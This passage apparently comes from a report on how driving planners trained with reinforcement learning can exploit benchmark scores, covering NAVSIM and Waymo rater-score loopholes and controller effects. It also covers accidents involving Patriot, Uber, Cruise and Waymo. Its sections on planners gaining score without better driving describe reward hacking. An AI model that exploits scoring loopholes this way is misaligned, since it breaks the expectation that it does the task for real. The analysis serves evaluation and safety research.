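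NoRD is the counterexample, because its score rose more than any other while its direction compliance and jitter both improved. It started from a much lower score and so had more ordinary mistakes to correct. It also chooses from a fixed set of paths derived from human driving, which may rule out erratic plans, but Zhu and colleagues did not test that explanation.

NoRD's progress score is also easy to misread. Its reported progress rose by 0.091, mostly because it passed the collision and road checks in more scenes, while its planned speed fell slightly. PDMS counts progress as zero in any scene where the car fails one of these checks, and the share of scenes that NoRD passed rose from 81.7 to 92.3 percent. Within the passed scenes, its progress barely changed, from 0.846 to 0.847.

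### Limits that planners rarely reach

Comfort has a weight of 2 in the formula but hardly affects the score. Zhu and colleagues found only 410 comfort failures in 291,504 evaluations, or 0.14 percent. No planner could fail one of the six comfort checks, because the simple car model always gives a sideways acceleration of zero. Planners that stay within the comfort limits all get the same comfort score, however smoothly they drive.

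This leaves many plans tied. The newer DiffusionDrive generated 800 candidate paths for each of 450 difficult scenes. In 274 scenes, at least two candidates tied for the top score, and these ties included about 147 candidates on average. The tied candidates varied widely in how sharply they turned, but PDMS did not rank the gentler ones higher.

The researchers found a similar effect in nuPlan, a simulator in which the planner keeps updating its plan as the car moves. Reinforcement learning raised the overall score of the Plan-R1 planner from 0.855 to 0.889, and the car stayed on the road more often. The average peak in forward-and-backward jerk also rose, from 0.765 to 0.901 metres per second cubed, but the pass-or-fail comfort term did not clearly change.

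Replacing the comfort threshold with a continuous measure would not have changed the ranking here. Zhu and colleagues tried three such measures on the two versions of DiffusionDrive. The newer version kept 65 to 98 percent of its lead, partly because all three were still applied to the motion after NAVSIM's controller had smoothed it.

### A controller that smooths the plan

The benchmark scores the motion of the simulated car, which can be much smoother than the planned path. After reinforcement learning, the average peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 metres per second squared, but the simulated car's peak forward acceleration rose only from 0.88 to 1.20.

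Zhu and colleagues tested how much this affected the score by smoothing the positions in the newer DiffusionDrive's plans. The smoothing removed 70 to 74 percent of the heading jitter but changed the average PDMS by less than 0.01. Evening out the speed changes in Qwen-Drive's plans nearly halved the sharpest one and changed the score by 0.0002.

Controllers are meant to smooth a planner's output, so getting a comfortable ride from a jagged plan is not necessarily a fault, as Zhu and colleagues themselves point out. But a good score then reflects the planner and the controller together, so it may not hold with a different controller.

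These edits resemble Knox and colleagues' test for loopholes. The wrong-way and right-way paths had nearly identical scores, as did the jagged and smoothed plans. These faults therefore brought the planners no extra reward, and the score appears not to account for them.

A search method called TOAD comes closer to exploitation. It leaves a trained planner unchanged and searches for paths with a higher predicted score. After one round on the difficult scenes, the paths with the highest predicted scores gained 0.008 in actual PDMS, while direction compliance fell from 0.94 to 0.91. Nobody rescored those paths with only the direction corrected, so it is unclear whether the worse compliance contributed to the gain. TOAD's normal settings penalise discomfort and large departures from the original plan. In later rounds, the search with these penalties selected paths with better direction compliance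 than the unrestricted search did.

### When the gains reversed

An open-loop score cannot measure how a planner handles the results of its own decisions. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran the planners in WorldEngine, a closed-loop simulator that renders new camera images from the car's current position. Each planner produced a new plan every half second for four seconds. Other traffic still followed its recorded paths.

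They carried out each planner's plans in two ways. In one, the same kind of controller as in NAVSIM steered the car towards the planned path. In the other, called playback, the simulator placed the car exactly at the position planned for half a second later. The scenes, planner settings, scoring and each planner's first plan were the same in both. The table gives average PDMS before and after optimisation on 288 scenes.

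| Planner | With a controller | With playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |
| TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | 0.761 → 0.854 |

Reinforcement learning improved the results of ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive when they were tested with the controller, but made them much worse when they were tested with playback instead. Qwen-Drive's score rose by 0.14 with the controller and fell by 0.39 with playback. The number of scenes in which it left the road fell from 66 to 27 with the controller and rose from 26 to 111 with playback. NoRD and TOAD improved in both tests.

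Repeated planning seems to be an important part of the explanation. When the researchers kept Qwen-Drive's first plan for the full four seconds, switching from the controller to playback changed the optimised planner's score by only about 0.005. In an earlier set of playback runs, 83 percent of its plans had the car slowing down between half a second and one second ahead. But the next plan usually set a higher speed for that moment, by an average of 2.2 metres per second, so the car often did not slow down. In one scene it accelerated from about 5 to 17 metres per second and left the road at a junction.

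Zhu and colleagues did not establish which part of the motion the controller had been correcting. ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive may have come to depend on a controller like the one that produced their training scores. Real cars have controllers and cannot jump to their planned positions, so playback is less realistic than simulation with a controller. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that these planners would drive worse on a road, but good evidence that a gain measured with one controller needs checking with another. The scenes were also unusually hard, because WorldEngine's developers had selected cases in which a different planner failed.

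### Does a higher score predict better driving?

Planners with a higher PDMS generally also score better in closed-loop driving. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for eight planners on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes and traffic that reacts to the car. The rank correlation between PDMS and the Bench2Drive driving score was 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They found no significant correlation for displacement error in a separate group of seven planners.

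The two rankings differed most for a planner called SafeDrive. It had the best collision, road and time-to-collision scores of the eight planners and ranked third on PDMS, but only fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues at Bosch attribute this to excessive caution, which Bench2Drive penalises and NAVSIM largely does not. But in their table, SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than two planners that beat it in closed loop, so caution alone may not explain the result.

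Eight planners are a small sample, they differ in their sensors, networks and training data, and Bench2Drive scores can vary by about 5 points between runs of the same planner. More importantly, a developer cannot use a correlation across planners to predict what will happen when one planner trains on the score. Better teams may build planners that do well on both benchmarks, but ReCogDrive's score can still rise while its closed-loop driving gets worse under playback. The two studies are compatible, and the before-and-after comparison is more relevant to anyone using PDMS as a reward.

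### What the second version repaired

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, introduced NAVSIM v2 and its Extended PDM Score, EPDMS. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) writes it as:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TL × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·C + 2·EC) / 16

DDC is driving-direction compliance and TL is traffic-light compliance. Both now multiply the whole score, so a serious wrong-way violation reduces it to 0. LK is lane keeping, and EC is extended comfort, which checks whether consecutive plans produce consistent motion.

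The second version also tests recovery from small errors. Its designers render camera images in advance from positions around the place the human driver reached after four seconds. The planner makes a plan from the original scene and then from each of these positions. The benchmark averages the scores from these positions, giving more weight to those closer to where the first plan ended, and multiplies the average by the score for the original scene. Other vehicles now respond to the car. In a comparison of 83 planners, the two-stage score explained about 80 percent of the variation in closed-loop scores, against 70 percent for a single-stage score.

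Adding direction compliance to the objective seems to help. When TOAD searched for a high predicted EPDMS instead of PDMS, average direction compliance on the original scenes rose slightly, from 0.9933 to 0.9944. The two versions of TOAD also differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new term.

The direction rule still permits some driving against traffic. It deducts nothing until the car has travelled 2 metres against traffic within about a second, so a car moving along the wrong side at 1.5 metres per second would lose no points. The rule also excludes intersections. In addition, EPDMS waives the planner's penalty for breaking a rule if the human driver broke the same rule in that scene. This filter is meant to allow manoeuvres such as briefly crossing into the opposite lane to pass an obstacle. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) describes the filter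 as setting the planner's score for that rule to 1. A planner could therefore stay in the opposite lane much longer than the human did without losing points.

The benchmark still judges comfort by thresholds, and it still scores motion after a controller has smoothed it. The new consistency check, extended comfort, does detect a problem that the old score missed. On the original scenes, ReCogDrive-2B's result on this check fell from 0.764 to 0.329 after reinforcement learning. But failing the check removes at most 2/16 of the score, and gains in progress or road-keeping can offset that loss.

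The gains of ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive disappeared in the full two-stage test. Their overall scores changed by between −0.008 and +0.003, too little to distinguish from no change, while NoRD gained 0.079. The test used rendered images even for the original scenes, so unfamiliar images may account for some of the difference. The planners were also trained on objectives other than EPDMS, so the test cannot show which faults training on EPDMS would produce.

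### Human ratings as a reward

Waymo's public dataset for end-to-end driving uses a different score, based on human judgement. For each scene, human raters have labelled the quality of up to three possible paths. The rater feedback score rewards a planner for staying close to a highly rated path.

In *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), several of them at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, identify two features of this score that a planner could exploit in training. The score checks the car's position only at 3 and 5 seconds, so a path could wander in between and still score well. It also takes the best match among the raters' paths, so a planner could overfit to whichever highly rated path is easiest to copy.

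They kept the standard score for evaluation but changed the reward used in training. The new reward scores the position at every second from 1 to 5. It also replaces the best match with a weighted average over all the raters' paths, in which higher-rated paths count for more. The weights depend only on the raters' labels, so the planner cannot change them by moving closer to one path.

Averaging could create its own loophole. Suppose two equally rated paths pass an obstacle on the left and on the right, too far apart for a car on one to earn credit for the other. Following either path exactly earns half the full reward. A path down the middle leads straight towards the obstacle, but if it is close enough to earn 60 percent credit from each, it earns 60 percent of the full reward. Using only the best match would favour the left or right path. Whether this can happen depends on how quickly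 credit falls with distance and how far apart the raters' paths are.

Lu and colleagues present both features as risks and do not report a planner exploiting them. With the changed reward and a more varied set of practice manoeuvres, their planner's standard score rose by 0.515 to 8.211 on 100 driving sequences held out from reinforcement learning. The recorded human driving scored 8.13. The planner's gain was 1.262 on the full set of 438 sequences, which includes the 338 used in that training. Another planner in their comparison, Curious-VLA, gained 1.33 on the full set but only 0.146 on the held-out sequences. Planners that had fitted the raters' particular paths would be expected to show such gaps, but ordinary overfitting to a small training set would also produce them.

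## Accidents in which hand-written rules played a part: Patriot, Uber and Cruise

Automated machines can also kill and injure people when no optimiser is searching for a higher score. In 2003 a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British aircraft, in 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and in 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street. In all three cases, engineers had written rules for how the machine should classify an object or respond to an emergency, and those rules did not fit what happened. Nothing in the main findings suggests that an optimiser exploited its objective.

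### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks targets by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon. But its crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters such as Patriot's own.

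Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. It had just begun to descend, at about 5,500 metres, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed the pilot and navigator. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the battery's radar display had indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards the Patriot crew. They queried the target electronically, got no reply and fired, as their rules of engagement allowed.

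Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to that query. Its programmed criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. A Tornado descending towards its base met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

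The query was part of a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), in which an aircraft automatically answers a coded signal. Two types of IFF signal could have identified the Tornado:

- **Mode 4** is encrypted. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the aircraft did not answer. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave its crew no warning. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shooting.
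- **Mode 1** is unencrypted, and all coalition aircraft in Iraq used it. The battery had not loaded the codes, possibly because it lacked a direct link to its headquarters. If the power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF system, Mode 1 would not have helped either, but the inquiry still counted the missing codes as a contributory factor.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, so they knew little about the surrounding air traffic. They had about a minute to decide. Their Army training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

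The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the rules of engagement and aircraft routes planned without regard to the Patriot batteries. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

In April 2003, Patriot missiles also shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi missile.

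The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls behind such incidents. The Mode 4 identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence units shared too little information with one another. Patriot operated largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust its software. The board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design, but in Iraq there were nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. It recommended giving operators more control.

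With so few enemy missiles, even a very accurate classifier can produce a high proportion of false alarms. If Patriot had flagged all nine missiles and wrongly flagged one coalition flight in 10,000, about four friendly aircraft would have been flagged, nearly a third of its alarms. Stricter criteria would reduce that number but might let a real missile through. Patriot's record against ballistic missiles was good, with eight successful engagements and one probable success.

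Of the three sources of harm described earlier, a badly drawn rule fits the Tornado case best. The radar was tracking a real object, but the system mislabelled it because the classification criteria were too broad. The missing IFF response was closer to a perception failure, because it left the system without the one fact that would have corrected the label. The inquiry does not suggest that the criteria came from training or from tuning against a score.

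### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data and published the sequence of events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

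| Seconds before impact | How the system classified the woman | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Nowhere, or along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
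| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected her in time, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it lost the evidence that she was moving across the road.

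The software also predicted movement partly from the usual goal of each type of object. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane, but it assigned no goal to unknown objects or to pedestrians away from a crossing. It could still predict that such pedestrians would cross if it tracked them consistently as pedestrians, which it failed to do here. The situation was foreseeable, because Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and the company trained its operators to watch for people crossing between junctions.

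At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the system detected an emergency.

### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 metres per second squared or jerk above 5 metres per second cubed. When the system detected one, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber called *action suppression*, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second, but received no alert when it began. Uber added the delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres.

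The delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact. If the permitted braking could still have prevented the crash, the system would have applied it. Otherwise, it was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, even though harder braking could have made the impact less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

Removing the delay alone would probably not have prevented the crash. Under Uber's jerk limit, braking took 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted strength. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking within Uber's limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed to between 30 and 35 mph. The system had already lost more than four seconds by incorrectly predicting the pedestrian's path.

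Volvo's emergency braking might have done better, but Uber disabled it whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

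The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause, rather than any of these design choices. It attributed that failure to her phone, which distracted her throughout the trip. She was streaming a television show and spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. Investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and begin to respond.

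They also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which they attributed to a weak safety culture. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The investigators cited research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation, especially when it rarely fails.

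The changing labels were a perception error. The discarded tracking history, the missing goal for pedestrians and the braking delay were faults in the rules. The operator's inattention, which the NTSB put first, fits none of the three sources of harm, because they describe faults inside the machine and Uber's safety plan also depended on the person supervising it.

### A safe place to stop

A driverless car that cannot continue its trip should end it safely by reaching a stable stopped state, which engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. Stopping in a traffic lane may qualify, but pulling over is often better because it keeps the car from blocking traffic or being hit from behind.

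On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* reports that the Cruise car could not stop in time and struck her as well. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres), and stopped on top of her. She survived with serious injuries.

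Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate the technical causes. Exponent found that the car had accurately tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle before they collided, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. But the car misclassified its own collision with her as a side impact, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. Exponent also found that the car failed to detect the pedestrian's location and was wrong about its own position, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

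The investigation was not fully independent. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and Koopman (2024) describes the published technical report as redacted. But Exponent's main findings were unfavourable to the company that paid for them, and Cruise gave a similar account when it recalled the software.

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, the company's system performed a manoeuvre after a collision to minimise safety risks and other disruption. Whether the car pulled over or stayed put depended on who else was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. Pulling over may have been a sensible response to the impact as the system had classified it.

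A minimal risk condition describes the state a car should reach, but the woman was injured further while the car was moving to reach it. A car parked at the kerb is in a stable stopped state even if it dragged someone there. A safer rule would also cover the danger of moving, and would keep the car still whenever it had lost track of a nearby pedestrian. The car had tracked this woman moments earlier, so such a rule might have worked even though the car then lost her position.

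Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November 2023 because a fault could make a car pull over when it should have stayed still, including after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. NHTSA (2023), the federal road-safety regulator, warned that further movement could increase the risk of injury or cause another crash. Cruise fixed the fault with a software update.

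Fox Business also reports Cruise's estimate that, without the update, its cars might have had a similar collision that risked serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles on average. At those rates, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95 percent chance of at least one such collision. Road testing was therefore unlikely to reveal the fault, but engineers could have tested for it in simulation or with a dummy if they had thought of it.

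This was a perception error followed by a rule that made its consequences worse. Cruise's statement that the manoeuvre would "minimize" risk describes a design aim and doesn't show that the software was minimising a cost function. Even if it was, the misread collision would explain the bad choice without any loophole in that function.

### Were these ordinary engineering failures?

One can reasonably see all three accidents as ordinary engineering failures. Safety engineers were dealing with incomplete requirements, faulty equipment, missing backups and inattentive operators long before anyone worried about reward hacking. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the Tempe crash "predictable and avoidable" in a statement attached to the report.

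Uber's repairs were ordinary too. It changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed, and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the braking delay, raised the jerk limit to 20 metres per second cubed and allowed hard braking even when it could only make a crash less severe. In Uber's simulation of the accident, a later version of the software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

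But people who adjust a system to improve a measured number are also optimising a proxy. Uber's braking delay is the most likely example of this among these cases. False alarms are frequent and easy to count. Real emergencies are rare, and an attentive operator may intervene before anyone sees what the software would have done.

Suppose a test fleet records 1,000 emergency alarms, of which 998 are false and two are real. A one-second delay prevents 900 unnecessary manoeuvres, and operators deal with both real emergencies, so the test results show 90 percent fewer false alarms and no crashes. The danger of the delay appears only when an operator looks away during a real emergency. A longer delay would probably reduce false alarms further, and a car that never braked hard would have none. The number of false alarms is therefore a hackable proxy for safety under the definition by Skalse and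 colleagues.

The evidence that Uber made this mistake is incomplete. The NTSB records that Uber introduced the delay because of concern about false alarms, but not that Uber chose the length of the delay to minimise them. After the crash, Uber shortened the delay in stages before removing it, and reported no increase in false alarms at speeds up to 25 mph. If the same had been true of the older software at 45 mph, the delay would not have reduced false alarms, and there would have been no loophole to exploit. It is impossible to tell whether it was, because Uber's report covers only improved software at lower speeds.

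The NTSB accepted that a brief delay could be reasonable in an experimental system. It was more concerned that the system combined the delay with not braking when braking could only soften a crash, while other safeguards were missing. The investigators also noted that a developer could improve its disengagement figures in California by making its software hand over control less readily.

The Patriot and Uber systems handled false alarms in opposite ways. Patriot's broad criteria reduced the chance of missing an incoming missile but raised the chance of targeting a friendly aircraft. Uber's system delayed its response, which made unnecessary braking less likely but left less time to avoid a person. Judging Patriot only by missed missiles, or Uber only by unnecessary braking, would have made these problems worse. To set criteria or delays like these well, engineers need to estimate how often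 real threats and false alarms occur, and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

Tuning by hand still differs from training a controller. An engineer usually tries a few values for a setting whose purpose is clear, while a learning algorithm can try millions of variations and find behaviour that nobody anticipated. Faults are also easier to remove from written rules. After the Tempe crash, Uber's engineers could find and remove the one-second delay in their design. A neural network trained to avoid false alarms might delay its response for just as long, but its engineers would have no single rule to delete.

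## Waymo's recalls for school buses and closed lanes

Waymo's engineers also found and removed a specific fault after the company's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in the autumn of 2025, but the violations continued. A year later, Waymo took its cars off American freeways because they kept entering closed lanes, again despite a software update that should have prevented this. Waymo reports no collisions in either series of incidents. It had to explain both to regulators, and its filings are a rare account of how a modern driving system handled conflicting demands.

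### Twenty citations in Austin

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, and wait until it has finished loading or unloading. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The regulator NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought there had very likely been other incidents.

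School districts soon reported more cases. Atlanta's schools had recorded six since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Austin's school district listed 19 since the start of its school year. In one, a Waymo car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children travel to and from school. By 1 December the district had issued its 20th citation, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. The violations had averaged about 1.5 a week.

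Waymo updated its cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The recall formally recorded a defect that the company believed it had already fixed, so no car had to return to a workshop.

### Why the cars drove on

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that it designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. When a car was yielding to a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car might be in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, so it moved the car on.

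This feature existed before the violations, but Waymo says it caused them only after a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The November update stopped the software from ranking "don't block others" above "stay still for a loading school bus".

On this account, two faults combined. The software wrongly predicted that a bus picking up children was trying to get past, and it wrongly gave clearing the way priority over staying stopped. A car must stay stopped for a loading school bus even if it is in the way. The earlier prediction method had apparently masked the second fault, so a long run of correct stops before August would not have revealed it.

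The explanation does not seem to account for all the violations. Waymo linked 12 citations to this behaviour, all dated between 25 September and 14 November, and dated the first known event to 22 September. But Atlanta's count of violations began in May, before the August release, and Austin's count alone reached 20.

### A wrong answer from remote assistance

One later violation certainly involved another factor. On the morning of 12 January 2026, eight weeks after Waymo finished the update, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction on an undivided road in Austin. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop.

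The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to Waymo's remote assistance staff, who advise the company's cars. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved.

The agent's answer was wrong, but Waymo had also designed the system so that one wrong answer could override a correct stop. The car was empty, so waiting would have done very little harm. A more cautious design might require a second opinion before a car passes a possible school bus, or might keep the car still while its cameras detect flashing red lights. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't explain why the agent answered as they did, or what the car's software had detected.

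The NTSB is also investigating a violation two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route, and another on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. The agency has not yet determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

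### Did the school-bus update work?

In early November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query investigates whether a recall has fixed the defect. NHTSA opened this one because "a majority of incidents" came after the date of the remedy, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

The school districts' published counts don't show such a majority. Austin had listed 19 violations by 20 November 2025 and about two dozen by January 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). NHTSA presumably has later reports, or reports from elsewhere.

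Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. At Austin's earlier rate of 1.5 violations a week, we would expect about 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between the start of April and early November, and about six even at a fifth of that rate. If Waymo kept driving at school hours and the district kept looking for violations as carefully as before, a count of zero is good evidence that the cars improved.

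But it is evidence that whatever Waymo changed later helped. Violations continued for about four months after the November update, so that update was at best a partial remedy. The number of citations also depends on whether someone records each violation and acts on it. NHTSA could measure the improvement more directly by asking how often vehicles running each software version encountered a stopped school bus and how often they then passed it illegally.

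### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering the public driverless freeway rides in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones marking a closure and into lanes with active construction. A passenger in one May incident told CBS News that the car sped up despite construction signs, lights and police ahead (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

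Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the cars could enter construction zones at speed because the software was "inappropriately prioritizing" the need to avoid other dangers on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the zone. A software update addressed both possible causes and slowed the car whenever it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

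The incidents started again in the autumn. Waymo's next filing on the subject, recall 26E086, lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 5 November, three cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic.

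On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets. It filed the closed-lane recall, which covered 4,488 vehicles, on 19 November. On 30 November it was still working on a fix, and the only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. California will lift the ban when Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

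The June update didn't solve the problem, though it may have reduced it. Waymo counted 13 incidents in April and May and 11 in October and November, but it's hard to tell whether the rate fell without knowing how many freeway miles its cars drove in each period.

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to in May 2026. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. Uber's software in Tempe also stopped using information it needed when it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions. Waymo finished updating its cars for the hand-signal fault on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

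### Perception, a missing rule or a bad trade

A car that illegally passes a school bus or enters a closed lane may have failed to detect the stop arm or the cones, or its software may have had no rule for the situation. The violation could be loophole exploitation only if the car's planner gave too little weight to obeying the law relative to another goal, such as making progress along the route.

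Waymo's school-bus filing describes a bad trade-off caused by a bad prediction. The car had already begun to yield, so it had presumably detected the bus, but the software then put making way for other vehicles above staying still. Making way is normally good driving, and the filing does not suggest that the car was trying to finish its trip sooner.

The construction-zone filing is harder to interpret. Waymo says that the Phoenix cars did not recognise the closures, which suggests a perception error. It says that the seven Bay Area cars did not recognise the closures "and/or" gave priority to avoiding other hazards, but not which cause applied to which car. Here too, the software may have traded one danger against another.

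A different Waymo recall, from May 2026, more clearly rules out a perception failure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane and slowed but did not stop. Stopping on a fast road is dangerous, so this may be another bad trade-off, or the software may have lacked a rule requiring a stop.

None of this shows whether an optimiser exploited its objective. "Prioritizing" could refer to an order of rules written by an engineer, weights in a cost function, or a preference that a neural network learned in training. Waymo uses reinforcement learning to improve its driving, but its filings don't connect that training to these faults. The public evidence makes a pure perception failure unlikely for the 12 school-bus citations, but otherwise doesn't show which explanation is correct.

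Waymo's own logs could probably show why the software acted as it did. For each incident, investigators would need the objects the software detected, its predictions for other vehicles, the paths it considered, the score or rule used to choose between them, and any messages to and from remote assistance. They could then rerun the scene in simulation and change one thing at a time.

| Explanation | What the logs would contain | What a rerun would show |
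|---|---|---|
| Perception error | A missing or mislabelled stop arm, cone or sign | The car obeys the law once it receives the correct objects |
| Missing rule | Correct objects, but no requirement to stop or keep out | The car breaks the law however little it gains by doing so |
| Bad trade | Correct objects, and a legal duty that another consideration outweighed | The car obeys or breaks the law depending on the length of the wait or the size of the other hazard |

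If a car in simulation stays behind a school bus for 20 seconds but drives on after 60, with everything else unchanged, its planner is probably weighing the legal duty to stop against the delay, because a car that had missed the stop arm would have no reason to wait.

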